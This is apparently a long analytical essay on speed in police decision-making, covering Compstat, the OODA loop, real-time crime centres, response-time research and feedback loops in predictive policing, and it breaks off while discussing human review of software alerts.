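Police managers work under less pressure than officers in the field. Bond and Morreale, in *Elements of Decision-Making in Police Organizations*, point out that managers usually have time to reflect and collect data before they decide. But in the early 1990s, New York's police managers lacked recent data. Vincent Henry, in *Managing Crime and Quality of Life Using Compstat*, describes how officers wrote crime reports by hand, clerks typed them, and other staff keyed parts of them into a mainframe computer, leaving out the exact address. The statistics appeared several months after the crimes.

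Compstat, which the New York Police Department introduced in 1994, reduced the delay to days. It is a management process with four principles: timely and accurate information, effective tactics, rapid deployment, and relentless follow-up. Each precinct kept a daily count of seven major crimes and, in the early days, sent it to headquarters every week on a floppy disk. Staff combined the counts on Monday and delivered a report by Tuesday morning, with data up to midnight on Sunday. Senior officers then held meetings to question precinct commanders about crime in their areas. The week's first meeting usually began at 7 a.m. on Wednesday. By then the newest crime in the report was 55 hours old and the oldest from that week was just over nine days old.

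Kevin Walsh and Vincent Henry connected Compstat to Boyd's loop in *Compstat, OODA Loops and Police Performance Management* (2008). The two cycles fit together fairly easily. Crime counts and maps provide the observations. Commanders and their superiors orient by working out why robberies have risen in one area, then decide on a tactic and act by deploying officers. The follow-up supplies feedback, since the next report shows whether robberies fell.

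Under Compstat, senior officers also began to review decisions after they were made rather than before. Henry argues that middle managers know their areas best and need the authority to make important decisions without prior approval, and that their superiors should hold them to account afterwards. Boyd also wanted commanders to rely less on explicit orders. Removing prior approval makes a department quicker, but a superior who first hears of a bad operation at the next week's meeting is too late to stop it.

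Henry accepts rough figures for the sake of speed. If a report shows a 5% rise in robberies, he argues, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 4.8% or 5.2%, because managers still know about a spike that needs attention. This argument addresses counting errors but not chance variation. Suppose a precinct averages 20 robberies a week. If they occur independently, the weekly count will typically vary by about √20, or 4.5, in either direction. An increase from 20 to 21 is a 5% rise but gives almost no evidence that robberies are becoming more common, so a commander who moves patrols because of it is acting quickly on a poor orientation.

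The follow-up step has proved difficult too. *Making Sense of COMPSTAT* (2007), which draws on fieldwork in the American cities of Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark, concludes that all three police departments adopted the system in response to strong pressure to appear progressive and successful. They put most effort into the parts that would bring them credit, introduced these with as little disruption to existing routines as possible, and were less successful at rigorously assessing their own performance. Three departments cannot represent every force, but the researchers chose these because they had gone furthest with Compstat, so half-hearted adoption is a poor explanation for their difficulty with assessment.

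Without that assessment, a department can complete the cycle every week and learn very little. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe has warned that Compstat became "whack-a-mole" policing, after the arcade game in which players hit each mole as it pops up. His *Whack-a-mole policing* proposes Britain's National Intelligence Model as a starting point for reform.

In 2008 William Bratton, who had introduced Compstat as New York's police commissioner, and Sean Malinowski imagined a faster version, in which sensors would constantly supply data to a set of performance measures and weekly meetings would be far too slow. The criminologist Dean Wilson notes in *Policing* (2025) that they borrowed from the way large retailers manage their workers.

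### One call through a real-time crime centre

A real-time crime centre is a police unit that uses live cameras, sensors and databases to guide officers during incidents. PERF's *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), from an association of American police executives, gives an example from February 2024. A man who had killed a woman in New York stabbed two others in neighbouring cities in Arizona and fled in a stolen vehicle. Police in nearby Scottsdale heard a broadcast about the attacks. Licence plate readers tracked the vehicle into the city, and staff at the centre turned traffic cameras to find it. They located it in a shopping mall's car park, then used the mall's own cameras and a drone.

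Some departments also use drones as first responders, sending one to the scene at once to try to get there before any officer. Suppose a woman calls to say that a man with a knife is chasing someone across a supermarket car park. A drone is waiting on a roof one mile away and flies at 40 miles an hour. The nearest patrol car is two miles away by road and averages 20 miles an hour. The times below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in a real department.

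| Time since the call began | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 1:00 | Maps the caller's location and shares the call record | A call taker questions the woman and types her answers |
| 1:00 to 1:15 | Lists nearby cameras, patrols and drones | A dispatcher sends a patrol and a pilot approves the launch |
| 1:15 to 2:45 | Flies the drone along its route | The pilot supervises the flight while an analyst checks fixed cameras |
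| 2:45 to 7:15 | Sends live video to the centre and the patrol car | The analyst interprets the video and briefs the officers |
| 7:15 onwards | Continues the video and keeps a record | The officers arrive and decide what to do |

The drone arrives four and a half minutes before the patrol car. This speeds up observation without making anyone decide faster. The analyst might use the time to see that the man is holding a phone, or that he is running away from someone else. Faster observation here leaves more time for orientation, as long as the department doesn't respond by demanding a faster decision.

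It can also spread a mistake. If the analyst tells the patrol that the man has a knife, the officers arrive expecting one without having seen it themselves. A careful analyst would say that he sees a dark object in the man's right hand but cannot tell what it is, which takes a few more words but lets the officers judge for themselves.

Vendors now want software to do more of the interpreting. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) describes Motorola products that combine number plate readers, body cameras and dispatch software. Motorola also offers AI tools meant to turn emergency-call audio, camera footage and radio transcripts into a single stream of intelligence. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't establish how often the output is right. An officer who receives a single combined account may also have trouble telling which parts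 came from a caller and which from a camera.

Police departments' own figures mostly measure how much the centres do. Police1 (2025), a police news site, reports that Irvine, California, says its centre helped officers on more than 4,490 calls between its opening and 12 November 2025. So far that year, the department had recorded 11% less property crime and about 10% less violent crime than in the same period of 2024. The call count doesn't show how much time the centre saved, and the fall in crime may have had other causes.

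### Does arriving sooner solve more crimes?

Police forces valued fast responses long before they had drones. In the 1970s, researchers in Kansas City, Missouri, tested whether responding quickly worked, in a study published by the Kansas City Board of Police Commissioners (1977). Civilian observers rode with officers and recorded travel times, analysts took dispatch times from tapes of police communications, and interviewers collected further information by telephone and in person. According to *Response Time Analysis* (1979), a synopsis of the study, the data covered 7,101 calls between March 1975 and January 1976.

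According to a summary by Pinkerton, a security company, the researchers found that shorter travel times had little bearing on whether police caught an offender or cleared the case. Delays before the call help explain why. Suppose a shopkeeper waits 20 minutes to report a theft and the police take eight minutes to arrive. Halving the police response time cuts the total from 28 minutes to 24, and the thief has gone either way. The researchers also studied why citizens took so long to call.

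Four decades later, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2017), in *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates*, reached a different conclusion using records from Greater Manchester in England. Simply comparing fast and slow responses can mislead because police hurry to some kinds of call more than others. The economists therefore compared neighbouring places on opposite sides of a boundary between police divisions. Two houses on the same street may be much alike, but if one is a mile from its division's response station and the other is three miles from its own, officers will tend to reach them at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the crime.

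Their preferred estimate was that a 10% longer response, such as eleven minutes instead of ten, reduced the chance of clearing a crime by nearly five percentage points. This is a large effect, but it would be unwise to assume that halving the response time would bring five times the gain of a 10% cut. The estimate is also reliable only if the researchers accounted for other differences between divisions, such as more capable detectives on one side of the boundary.

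An earlier draft, *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Detection* (2015), reported stronger effects for higher-priority calls and identified part of the reason. When officers arrived sooner, a victim or witness was more likely to name a suspect. *In brief... Rapid response policing*, a summary for general readers, adds that fast responses also shortened the time needed to find offenders.

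The Manchester study is better evidence about cause and effect than the older one, but both can be right about their own time and place. Mobile phones make it easier to report a crime while it is happening, and a quick response matters more when the call comes quickly. In Manchester, speed seems to have worked by improving observation. Officers reached witnesses while the witnesses could still point someone out, and could then take as long as they needed to check what they were told. The result does not support deciding more quickly whom to arrest.

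The clearance rate measures the share of recorded crimes that police count as solved, so a higher rate does not prove that they made better decisions. To judge the decisions, researchers would also need to know how often officers stopped or arrested the wrong person, and whether they used force without good reason. A hurried arrest of an innocent man can raise the clearance rate until someone corrects the mistake.

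### What crime centres add

Seattle opened its crime centre in May 2025. According to the local television station KIRO 7, the police department analysed 220,000 calls after nine months and reported that officers and detectives were three times as likely to arrest a suspect when the centre's analysts supported them. The department also says the centre assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close ten of them.

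The first figure probably overstates the centre's effect. Analysts are more likely to help with a robbery in progress than with a noise complaint, and the robbery is more likely to end in an arrest even without their help. Suppose analysts assist with 1,000 serious calls, of which 300 lead to arrests, and don't assist with another 9,000 mostly minor calls, of which 900 do. The arrest rate would be 30% with support and 10% without it, even if the analysts contributed nothing. A fair test would compare similar calls with and without support.

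Independent researchers have tried to do this with quasi-experimental designs, which compare places or cases with and without a service that wasn't assigned at random. *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2024) used such a design to study Chicago's district centres. According to Police1's summary of results from the city, violent and property crime fell by 3% to 7% after the centres opened, while clearances rose by 5% for violent crime and 12% for property crime. These modest gains are far more believable than a threefold increase in arrests.

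A study in Miami found a larger effect on violent crime. Police1 reports that cases with the centre's support were 66% more likely to be solved, but the researchers found a 66% increase in the odds, which means a smaller increase in likelihood. If detectives clear 40% of cases without that support, the odds are 40 to 60, and raising them by 66% gives a clearance rate of about 53%, an increase of roughly a third. That would still be a substantial benefit, though the comparison may not account for some of the reasons certain cases received help.

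The Miami researchers found no significant difference in how long the cases took to clear, but the centre seems to have helped detectives solve cases they would otherwise have left open. A recording that shows an attacker's face can help solve a case even if a detective first watches it the next morning. Part of the value of crime centres may therefore lie in better evidence, although their supporters often talk about "real time".

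Other cities have built this slower work into their plans. Lawrence, Peterson and March (2025) explain in *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* that Baltimore modelled its centres on Chicago's and meant them to strengthen investigations as well as direct patrols. An evaluation that counts only response times would not show whether the centres strengthened investigations.

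Drones need the same kind of test. Recording that a drone arrived before a patrol car is easy, but evaluators would have to compare similar calls and determine what the earlier arrival changed. Officers might find a missing child sooner, or learn that a reported gun was a toy and approach more calmly. A drone might also let dispatchers cancel an unnecessary patrol.

### When the other person is not an opponent

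These studies measure how much speed helps the police, but in his model, Boyd assumed an enemy who is trying to win. According to another training article in Police Magazine, cycling through the loop faster than an adversary "ultimately leads to victory". Most police work offers no such victory. In the Kansas City sample, 82% of calls (5,793 of 7,101) did not involve a crime. Even when a crime has occurred, the first person an officer meets may be a victim or a witness.

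Compstat's founders nevertheless spoke in similar terms. Bratton described criminals as his "competitors", and Henry compares crime analysis to finding out an opponent's strength. The comparison works reasonably well for a gang that changes its habits to avoid patrols, but badly for a confused man who has stopped taking his medicine or a driver whose number plate is on an outdated list.

A deeper difficulty is that Boyd wanted to get inside enemies' loops to confuse them until they could no longer act together. An officer usually needs a person to understand him, because people can't obey an order they don't understand. Murgado has students defend a towel on their shoulder while reciting their social security number, and they always lose the towel because the task divides their attention. Several officers shouting different commands at a frightened driver may have much the same effect, and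 the driver's slow or wrong response can then look like defiance.

According to one Police1 article, the loop suits combat, but officers would rather talk suspects into complying. The article cites the International Association of Chiefs of Police for the claim that this succeeds about 99.96% of the time. That figure supports the limited point that force is rare, but it reveals little about dangerous confrontations if it counts every call, including those about traffic accidents and lost property.

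Murgado uses the loop to calm people. During a domestic dispute, he asked a furious woman about a painting in her living room. The question surprised her enough to interrupt her anger, and he could then start talking to her. He would describe this as breaking her loop. Boyd's methods also involve surprise, but Murgado used it to help her think more clearly, so the model can fit police work if the aim changes.

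The law also requires the police to slow down. In the United States, officers normally need a judge's warrant to search a home, and they must tell a suspect in custody about his right to silence before they question him. The police may have the wrong house or the wrong man, and the pause gives a judge a chance to notice weak evidence, or the suspect a chance to get advice. The popular reading of the loop treats such rules as friction that gives the other side time, and a department that sees them only that way overlooks their purpose.

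Emergencies are the best argument for training officers to decide quickly. If a gunman is shooting people in a school, officers who wait outside to gather more information may let more children die. Someone with a severe stab wound can bleed to death in minutes. For the same reason, American courts allow officers to enter a home without a warrant when someone inside urgently needs help. The rarity of such emergencies is no argument against training, since pilots also practise for engine failures that most of them will never face.

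This reply justifies speed where waiting is clearly more dangerous than acting, but on many calls it is not. The case for speed also depends on what the police do quickly. They can recall an ambulance or a drone, although a drone's camera may film people who have nothing to do with the call. Pointing a gun at someone or breaking down his door does harm that an apology cannot undo. A department can therefore send help as fast as possible and still ask its officers to take their time with the person they find.

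Training makes that division harder to maintain. Bertomen warns that a suspect only has to hide his intentions to get inside an officer's decision-making. The warning is sound for attackers, but an officer who applies it to everyone may mistake a calm manner for a disguise. Reaction training therefore needs to include scenarios where the right response is to wait.

### The "real-time cop" and the slow police force

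Wilson, a historian of police technology, examines a vision of policing as a constant flow of data in *Platform policing and the real-time cop* (2019). In this vision, machines keep adjusting police work as new information arrives. The "real-time cop" receives instructions from the system and supplies it with data through his cameras, location and reports. Wilson ties the vision to the commercial interests of the companies that build such systems, whereas *Tightening the OODA Loop* argues that military surveillance methods reinforce racial bias in policing.

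*Predictive Policing Management* traces the enthusiasm for technology in American policing to the 1920s, and the idea of automated patrol to the 1960s, when systems analysts wanted computers to help direct officers. In *Policing*, Wilson recalls that patrol cars, two-way radios and early computers all came with promises of modern, efficient forces, and that those promises did not work out as planned. These disappointments are a good reason to ask for results instead of demonstrations, but they do not show that current systems will fail, since today's software can do things that a 1960s computer could not.

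Wilson finds that, in practice, officers often resist crime-prediction software. Researchers studying its use in a British force met officers who doubted its accuracy and thought it threatened their professional skills. Some officers in Philadelphia were also suspicious, while others found such software useful. Research in Norway suggests that standard procedures and central control reduce officers' sense of autonomy and expertise, which is a less visible change. Officers may therefore gradually lose discretion even if they sometimes ignore the software's advice.

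*From pre-emption to slowness* more directly questions whether data-driven police forces are fast at all. It begins with a story that helped sell PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur. In Santa Cruz, California, the program sent officers to a car park, where they found two women looking into cars. The officers arrested them over outstanding warrants and drug possession, which did not prove that they were about to break into a car. Even this example of stopping crime just in time came from a program whose developers spoke of forecasting crime over the next 10 to 12 hours, longer than a normal working day.

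The study then examines two British cases. A national police unit had monitored social media for signs of disorder since 2012. Avon and Somerset Police began testing data software called Qlik Sense in 2016 and came to use it for more than 30 applications, including assessing the risk that known offenders posed. Staff at both insisted that professional judgement came before the software's results. In Avon and Somerset, they called the model a "triangulation tool" to use alongside referrals and intelligence reports, and managers admitted that it was sometimes wrong.

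The researchers describe this as deliberately inserting time for reflection. By "slowness" they mean having enough time to consider a particular person's circumstances, to disagree and to change course, not that everyone should work more slowly. They regard having this time as a condition of human agency. Boyd's later readers would call much of it orientation.

The study is useful evidence that new data systems do not automatically make police decisions faster. It is weaker evidence about how long those decisions take, because it relies on what police staff said and contains no timings. Managers also have a reason to stress human judgement when outsiders ask about an algorithm. The findings may not carry over to a crime centre, because software for planning and risk assessment leaves more time to think than an emergency call does.

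The study also found signs that the time for reflection could easily be lost. Avon and Somerset had a round-the-clock team, which staff described as a live cell, that supplied analyses to other teams, and managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers. Frontline staff could depart from the model, but they had to record and explain the decision. Such a record can expose a careless or prejudiced choice, but it also makes disagreeing with the model more work than agreeing, and an officer at the end of a long shift may go along with the model for that reason alone.

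## The argument that a tighter loop reinforces biased policing

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Critics fear that it sends officers back to the places they already watch most closely, which in many American cities are poor and minority neighbourhoods. Vagle makes this argument in terms of Boyd's loop in *Tightening the OODA Loop*. He combines claims about the military, speed, data and obedience, and each needs its own evidence because some could be true and others false.

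### Vagle's argument

Vagle begins by tracing police methods to the military. As American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan, contractors who had built surveillance and analysis systems for the military lost business and began selling to police departments. Armoured vehicles and sniper rifles drew more attention, but mostly special units used them. Vagle thinks intelligence software matters more because it works unnoticed inside systems that a whole department relies on.

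*Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation (Isaac, 2018), traces PredPol, the forecasting program used in Santa Cruz, to mathematical research that the Pentagon funded during the Iraq war to forecast casualties and insurgent attacks. This history helps explain why police bought such software, but it does not make the method biased or explain why it would do harm. The researchers had adapted a formula for earthquake aftershocks, and a program with no military past could produce the same patrol map from the same records.

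Vagle also argues that if organisations keep tightening the loop, it will eventually have "inverted into itself", meaning that they predict events instead of reacting to them, much as in White's "predict-act" stage. A burglary victim's call can start the cycle in ordinary policing, but in predictive policing the cycle starts with a forecast drawn from the records of earlier cycles.

Those records reflect what the police did as well as what offenders did. Vagle points to New York, where police made more than 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. Over half were of Black people, 30% of Hispanic people and 10% of White people. A federal court found the stop-and-frisk programme unconstitutional. Vagle argues that a department that feeds such records into software creates a data feedback loop in which the bias grows with every cycle.

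Isaac gives a clearer case of arrest records reflecting police strategy. New York's arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed how they enforced the law. The unit that patrolled public housing went from no such arrests to 3,769. Software trained on these figures would have treated a change in police priorities as a huge increase in drug use.

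Vagle argues that hierarchy makes officers more likely to defer to a machine. Soldiers learn to obey superiors, and he thinks they extend this habit to software that seems authoritative, which strengthens automation bias. He expects the same of police because their departments have a similar structure. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from the military and other fields, and some British and American officers have openly distrusted crime forecasts.

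### A failure of orientation

Vagle deliberately uses a simplified loop, which draws attention to speed. Boyd's fuller model better describes the problem as a failure of orientation, although Vagle never calls it that. The police mistake a map of recorded crime for a map of all crime. Each new record then seems to confirm the map, so they keep refining it instead of asking whether it was right.

Chicago's "heat list" shows how people can also misread a forecast. The list named about 400 people whom software had flagged as likely to be involved in violence. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a police commander visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, in late 2013 to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

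According to an evaluation that Isaac cites, Chicago officers rarely used the list to protect anyone from violence, but often used it to find leads in unsolved shootings. They treated a list of people at risk as a list of suspects, although a forecast that someone may be involved in a future shooting is not evidence that he committed a past one. Faster computing would not have prevented this mistake.

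### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a simple mathematical model to show how records and patrols affect each other. In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only patrol to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crimes in the other district that day.

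Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and an officer is equally likely to find a crime in either. The records, however, show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. The patrol goes to A 60% of the time, so the next recorded crime has a 60% chance of coming from A. After that record, A's expected share of the total is:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

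The same reasoning applies to every later record, so A's expected share stays at 60% however long the patrols continue. If the department had tossed a coin each day instead, the new records would have come equally from both districts, and A's share would have moved towards 50%.

Ensign and colleagues show that a district's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting records. If district A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, the distribution for A's share has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so A will usually end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If they had started with 6 and 4 records, the standard deviation would be about 15 points, and a few early finds could permanently decide which district got most of the patrols.

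In this example the loop preserves the old bias but does not, on average, increase it. Vagle's claim that every cycle reinforces bias is therefore too strong when officers find crime equally often in both districts. But the bias becomes more convincing as records accumulate. After many years they might show 6,000 crimes in A and 4,000 in B, and a manager will find a gap of 2,000 much harder to dismiss than a gap of 20.

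### When officers find more crime in one district

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, and the records start at 50 each. If these rates reflect the true amounts of crime, A should get two-thirds of the patrols, by the paper's standard that a district's share of police should match its share of crime. But A gains on B both because its patrols find more crime and because each find brings more patrols.

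Leaving chance aside, district A's records quadruple each time district B's double. When B has 100 records, A has 200, and when B has 500, A has 5,000, or 91% of the total. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

That proof is about the very long run. If the rates were 11% and 10% and each district again started with 50 records, the first district would have only about 61% of the records after nearly 13,000 had built up. A department might therefore replace its software before a small difference in rates mattered. Programs that discard old records can reach the long-run result sooner, because new finds make up more of their data.

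The rates could differ only because people in A spend more time on the street, where officers can see them, while people in B commit the same offences indoors. The model would still eventually send every patrol to A. This version of the argument best supports Vagle's concern about race and poverty.

Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police from a district that no officer is patrolling. If these reports reflect crime accurately and count as much as crimes officers find themselves, A's share in the example with rates of 20% and 10% settles at about 73%. That is too high, but much closer to two-thirds than to 100%.

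Reports have their own bias, however. Isaac cites a study of American crime surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims told the police about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-white victims were less likely to report. Another study he cites estimated that people in Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Software that relied on calls might send too few patrols to such neighbourhoods, so the bias can also leave victims without help.

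### How the correction works

As a simple remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose that the department leave out of the software's data a larger share of the crimes that officers find in districts they visit more often. If patrols go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the department would discard 90% of the crimes that officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B.

In the 60:40 example, district A gets 60% of the patrols, and the department keeps 40% of what they find. District B gets 40% of the patrols, and the department keeps 60% of what they find. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.24 for each district, so both add new records at the same rate. After 100 new records, the totals will be about 110 and 90, and A will have 55% of the records. After 900, they will be about 510 and 490, and A's share will be 51%.

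More generally, let *p* be the share of patrols that go to A. A adds records in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*) times its discovery rate, and B in proportion to (1 − *p*) × *p* times its own. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so the ratio of new records from A to those from B equals the ratio of their discovery rates. A department that doesn't want to discard data can instead keep every find and give it less weight the more patrols its district received. Reports from residents don't need this reduction, since they don't depend on where the patrols went.

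The researchers tested the remedy on PredPol's published algorithm, using data from Oakland, California. For each pair of areas, they ran 300 year-long simulations, using the previous 180 days of records to choose where to patrol each day. Without the remedy, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they stayed around the right ratio, though still with some noise. To use the remedy, police would only have to change the data they give the algorithm, not the algorithm itself.

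The correction removes the bias from patrolling one district more than another, but not the bias from offences being easier to find in one of them. If crime is equal in both districts but officers find twice as much in A because people there are outdoors, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not track actual crime.

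### Speed is not the cause

In the urn model, shorter cycles make patrols concentrate sooner, but they don't cause the concentration. Suppose a department needs 1,000 rounds of patrolling, recording and updating before one district receives nearly all its patrols. This takes about 19 years at one round a week and less than three years at one a day. A department that assigned officers once a year, using the previous year's arrests, would have the same problem.

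If a department redraws its map more often but sends out the same number of patrols, records build up at much the same pace and the outcome arrives only slightly sooner. Adding patrols speeds it up more.

A tighter loop can still do harm by completing more rounds before anyone checks the results. If an auditor compares the records with other evidence once a year, a department will have completed 52 rounds of a weekly loop, or 365 of a daily one, before the auditor notices a problem. Vagle is therefore right to worry about speed, but slowing the software would only delay the problem unless someone used the extra time to examine the data.

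### The Oakland simulation

To test whether real police records could mislead a forecasting program, researchers need another measure of crime. Lum and Isaac estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. A synthetic population is a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's make-up.

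The estimates showed drug use spread fairly evenly, but the drug crime in police records was concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents were non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to PredPol's published algorithm, which divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in each. Its formula is:

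λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here λ(*t*) is the forecast rate at time *t*, μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum covers each earlier recorded crime, at time *tᵢ*. Each of these crimes raises the forecast, and the increase then fades. θ is the expected number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a crime adds 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast at first, and about half as much a week later. Because the sum includes only recorded crimes, an unrecorded crime does not raise the forecast.

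For every day of 2011, the researchers noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black people would have faced these patrols at roughly twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This result involves no feedback, since the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in the records.

To study feedback, they reran the simulation, assuming that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in a targeted square by 20%. They added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares then rose further and further above those for other squares. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what would follow if patrols found more crime, but doesn't measure how much more they find.

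Lum and Isaac answered three main objections to the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where they worked. One was that people may use drugs away from home. Lum and Isaac replied that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes, and that their result about feedback did not depend on where users lived.

Critics also said that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG replied that drug crime was the useful test because police records could be compared with health surveys. According to Isaac's dissertation, a PredPol lobbyist had told San Francisco's police in emails that drug crime was among the offences the company could predict.

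The strongest objection is that PredPol normally uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum and Isaac answered that their data also included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that reporting varies between neighbourhoods too. They are right, but householders usually report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas police mostly learn of drug possession by looking for it. The Oakland result is therefore strong evidence against using police records to forecast drug crime, but much weaker evidence against using them to forecast burglary.

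Nor was it a test of a working system. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, Oakland's police turned predictive policing down.

### The Los Angeles trial

Los Angeles police used PredPol in a randomised trial in three of the city's divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from the trial. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either PredPol's method or a human analyst chose the boxes, based on forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Researchers picked at random each day which map officers received, and did not tell them which it was.

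The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The *p*-value was 0.70, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time. Total arrests in each division were also similar on both kinds of day.

Inside the boxes, however, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the software's, after an adjustment for the number of days. The researchers attributed the increase to the larger number of crimes in the boxes the software chose. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

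There were too few arrests inside the boxes to rule out a modest racial shift. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the software's (158 of 208). This gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real change.

Because the trial compared the software's maps with analysts' maps, it would show no difference if both were equally biased. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest, and only about 1.6% of contacts between police and the public in Los Angeles end in arrest.

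A trial that switches maps from day to day is also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Crimes that officers recorded on a software day could enter the data behind the next analyst's map, so any effect of feedback would spread to both methods. To measure it, researchers would have to assign whole areas to one method for years. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, helped found PredPol. Random assignment and published tables limit how much that interest could affect the results, but a replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence.

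The two studies are compatible. Lum and Isaac show that an algorithm can reproduce and magnify skewed records when police go looking for the crime in question. In the trial, which lasted several months and covered property crimes that victims usually report, replacing an analyst with software caused no detectable change in who was arrested. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if police apply the method to arrests or to offences that depend on officers' discretion.

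### From the trials to wider use

The benefits police hoped for are also uncertain. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software did better. Isaac cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime. The evaluation of Chicago's list found no measurable effect on homicides.

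Police interest in predictive policing preceded this evidence. In a 2014 survey reported by Motherboard, 38% of American departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years. The Californian cities of Richmond and Milpitas later ended their dealings with PredPol. The survey is too old to show how many departments use predictive policing in 2025 or 2026.

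Researchers rarely saw live forecasts. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, blamed this on companies that did not release their raw data. Its reporters obtained predictions that PredPol had delivered to police and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not.

PredPol's defence that its algorithm used no data on race is a poor one, since the urn model uses none either and still sends too many patrols to A. But the disparity alone doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong, because burglary may be more common in some of the targeted neighbourhoods. Settling this would require a measure of burglary that does not come from the police, like the one the health survey provided for drugs.

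Newer software may find patterns that PredPol's short formula could not. It would still rely on recorded crimes, so a more capable model does not remove the need for other evidence.

### Vagle's remedies

In *Tightening the OODA Loop*, Vagle asks police to judge their success by a community's overall health and quality of life instead of by stops, arrests and clearance rates. He does not want them to give up automated systems, but he argues that residents should be able to examine the systems and goals that guide patrols, and that software suppliers should have to be equally open. He also wants users to fully justify their decisions, going beyond "the machine told me so", and patrol officers to be free to solve problems in ways the software did not suggest.

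New measures of success could do the most to correct the police's orientation, provided they come from outside the loop. If a city surveyed equal numbers of people in A and B about crimes they had suffered, it would learn that the districts had equal levels of crime, whatever the patrol records showed. A measure that officers collected on patrol would not help, even if it concerned health instead of arrests.

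Transparency works less directly. Publishing the patrol map and the source of each record does not change the patrols or the records, but it would let an outsider work out how much of A's recorded crime came from extra patrols. Residents of B could also point out offences that the police had missed.

Requiring officers to justify their decisions is meant to stop them from deferring to the software, and Vagle cites experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias. The requirement does less about bad data. An officer who has to explain why she patrolled A can truthfully write that it had 6,000 recorded crimes and B only 4,000. That is a complete answer, but it relies on the same flawed records the software used. She would have to look further if she also had to give evidence that did not depend on where the police had been patrolling.

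## What happens to human review when time runs short

An officer needs time to find evidence that did not come from the software. Faster software can leave her more time for this or less, depending partly on the arithmetic of the time available and partly on how people treat the software's advice when they are in a hurry.

### Why the reviewer becomes the slowest step

Suppose the police are looking for a getaway van. Officers spend 45 minutes collecting and watching camera footage, a supervisor spends 10 minutes reviewing what they found, and sending a patrol takes another 5. Review takes up 17% of this 60-minute cycle. The department then buys software that does the officers' work in one minute. The cycle falls to 16 minutes, and the supervisor's 10-minute review now takes up 63% of it.

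The supervisor is now the main source of delay, as the commander was in the earlier military footage example. Halving his review time would shorten the new cycle by 31%, compared with 8% for the old one. Halving the software's one minute would shorten the new cycle by only 3%.

If the van will leave the city in 30 minutes, the old cycle is too slow to stop it. With the software, analysis takes one minute and sending the patrol takes five, which leaves 24 minutes for review. The supervisor could spend twice as long on the review as he used to and still finish in time.

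Faster analysis leaves more time for human review when a department only needs to meet a deadline. When managers want the shortest possible cycle, though, it adds pressure to shorten the review as well. A department that follows the popular reading of Boyd, in which the faster cycle wins, may cut the supervisor's time even when the decision isn't urgent.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can check them

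Software that analyses footage 45 times as fast can also search much more of it and raise more alerts. A simple ratio tells a department whether its reviewers can keep up:

load = (alerts per hour × seconds per review) ÷ (number of reviewers × 3,600)

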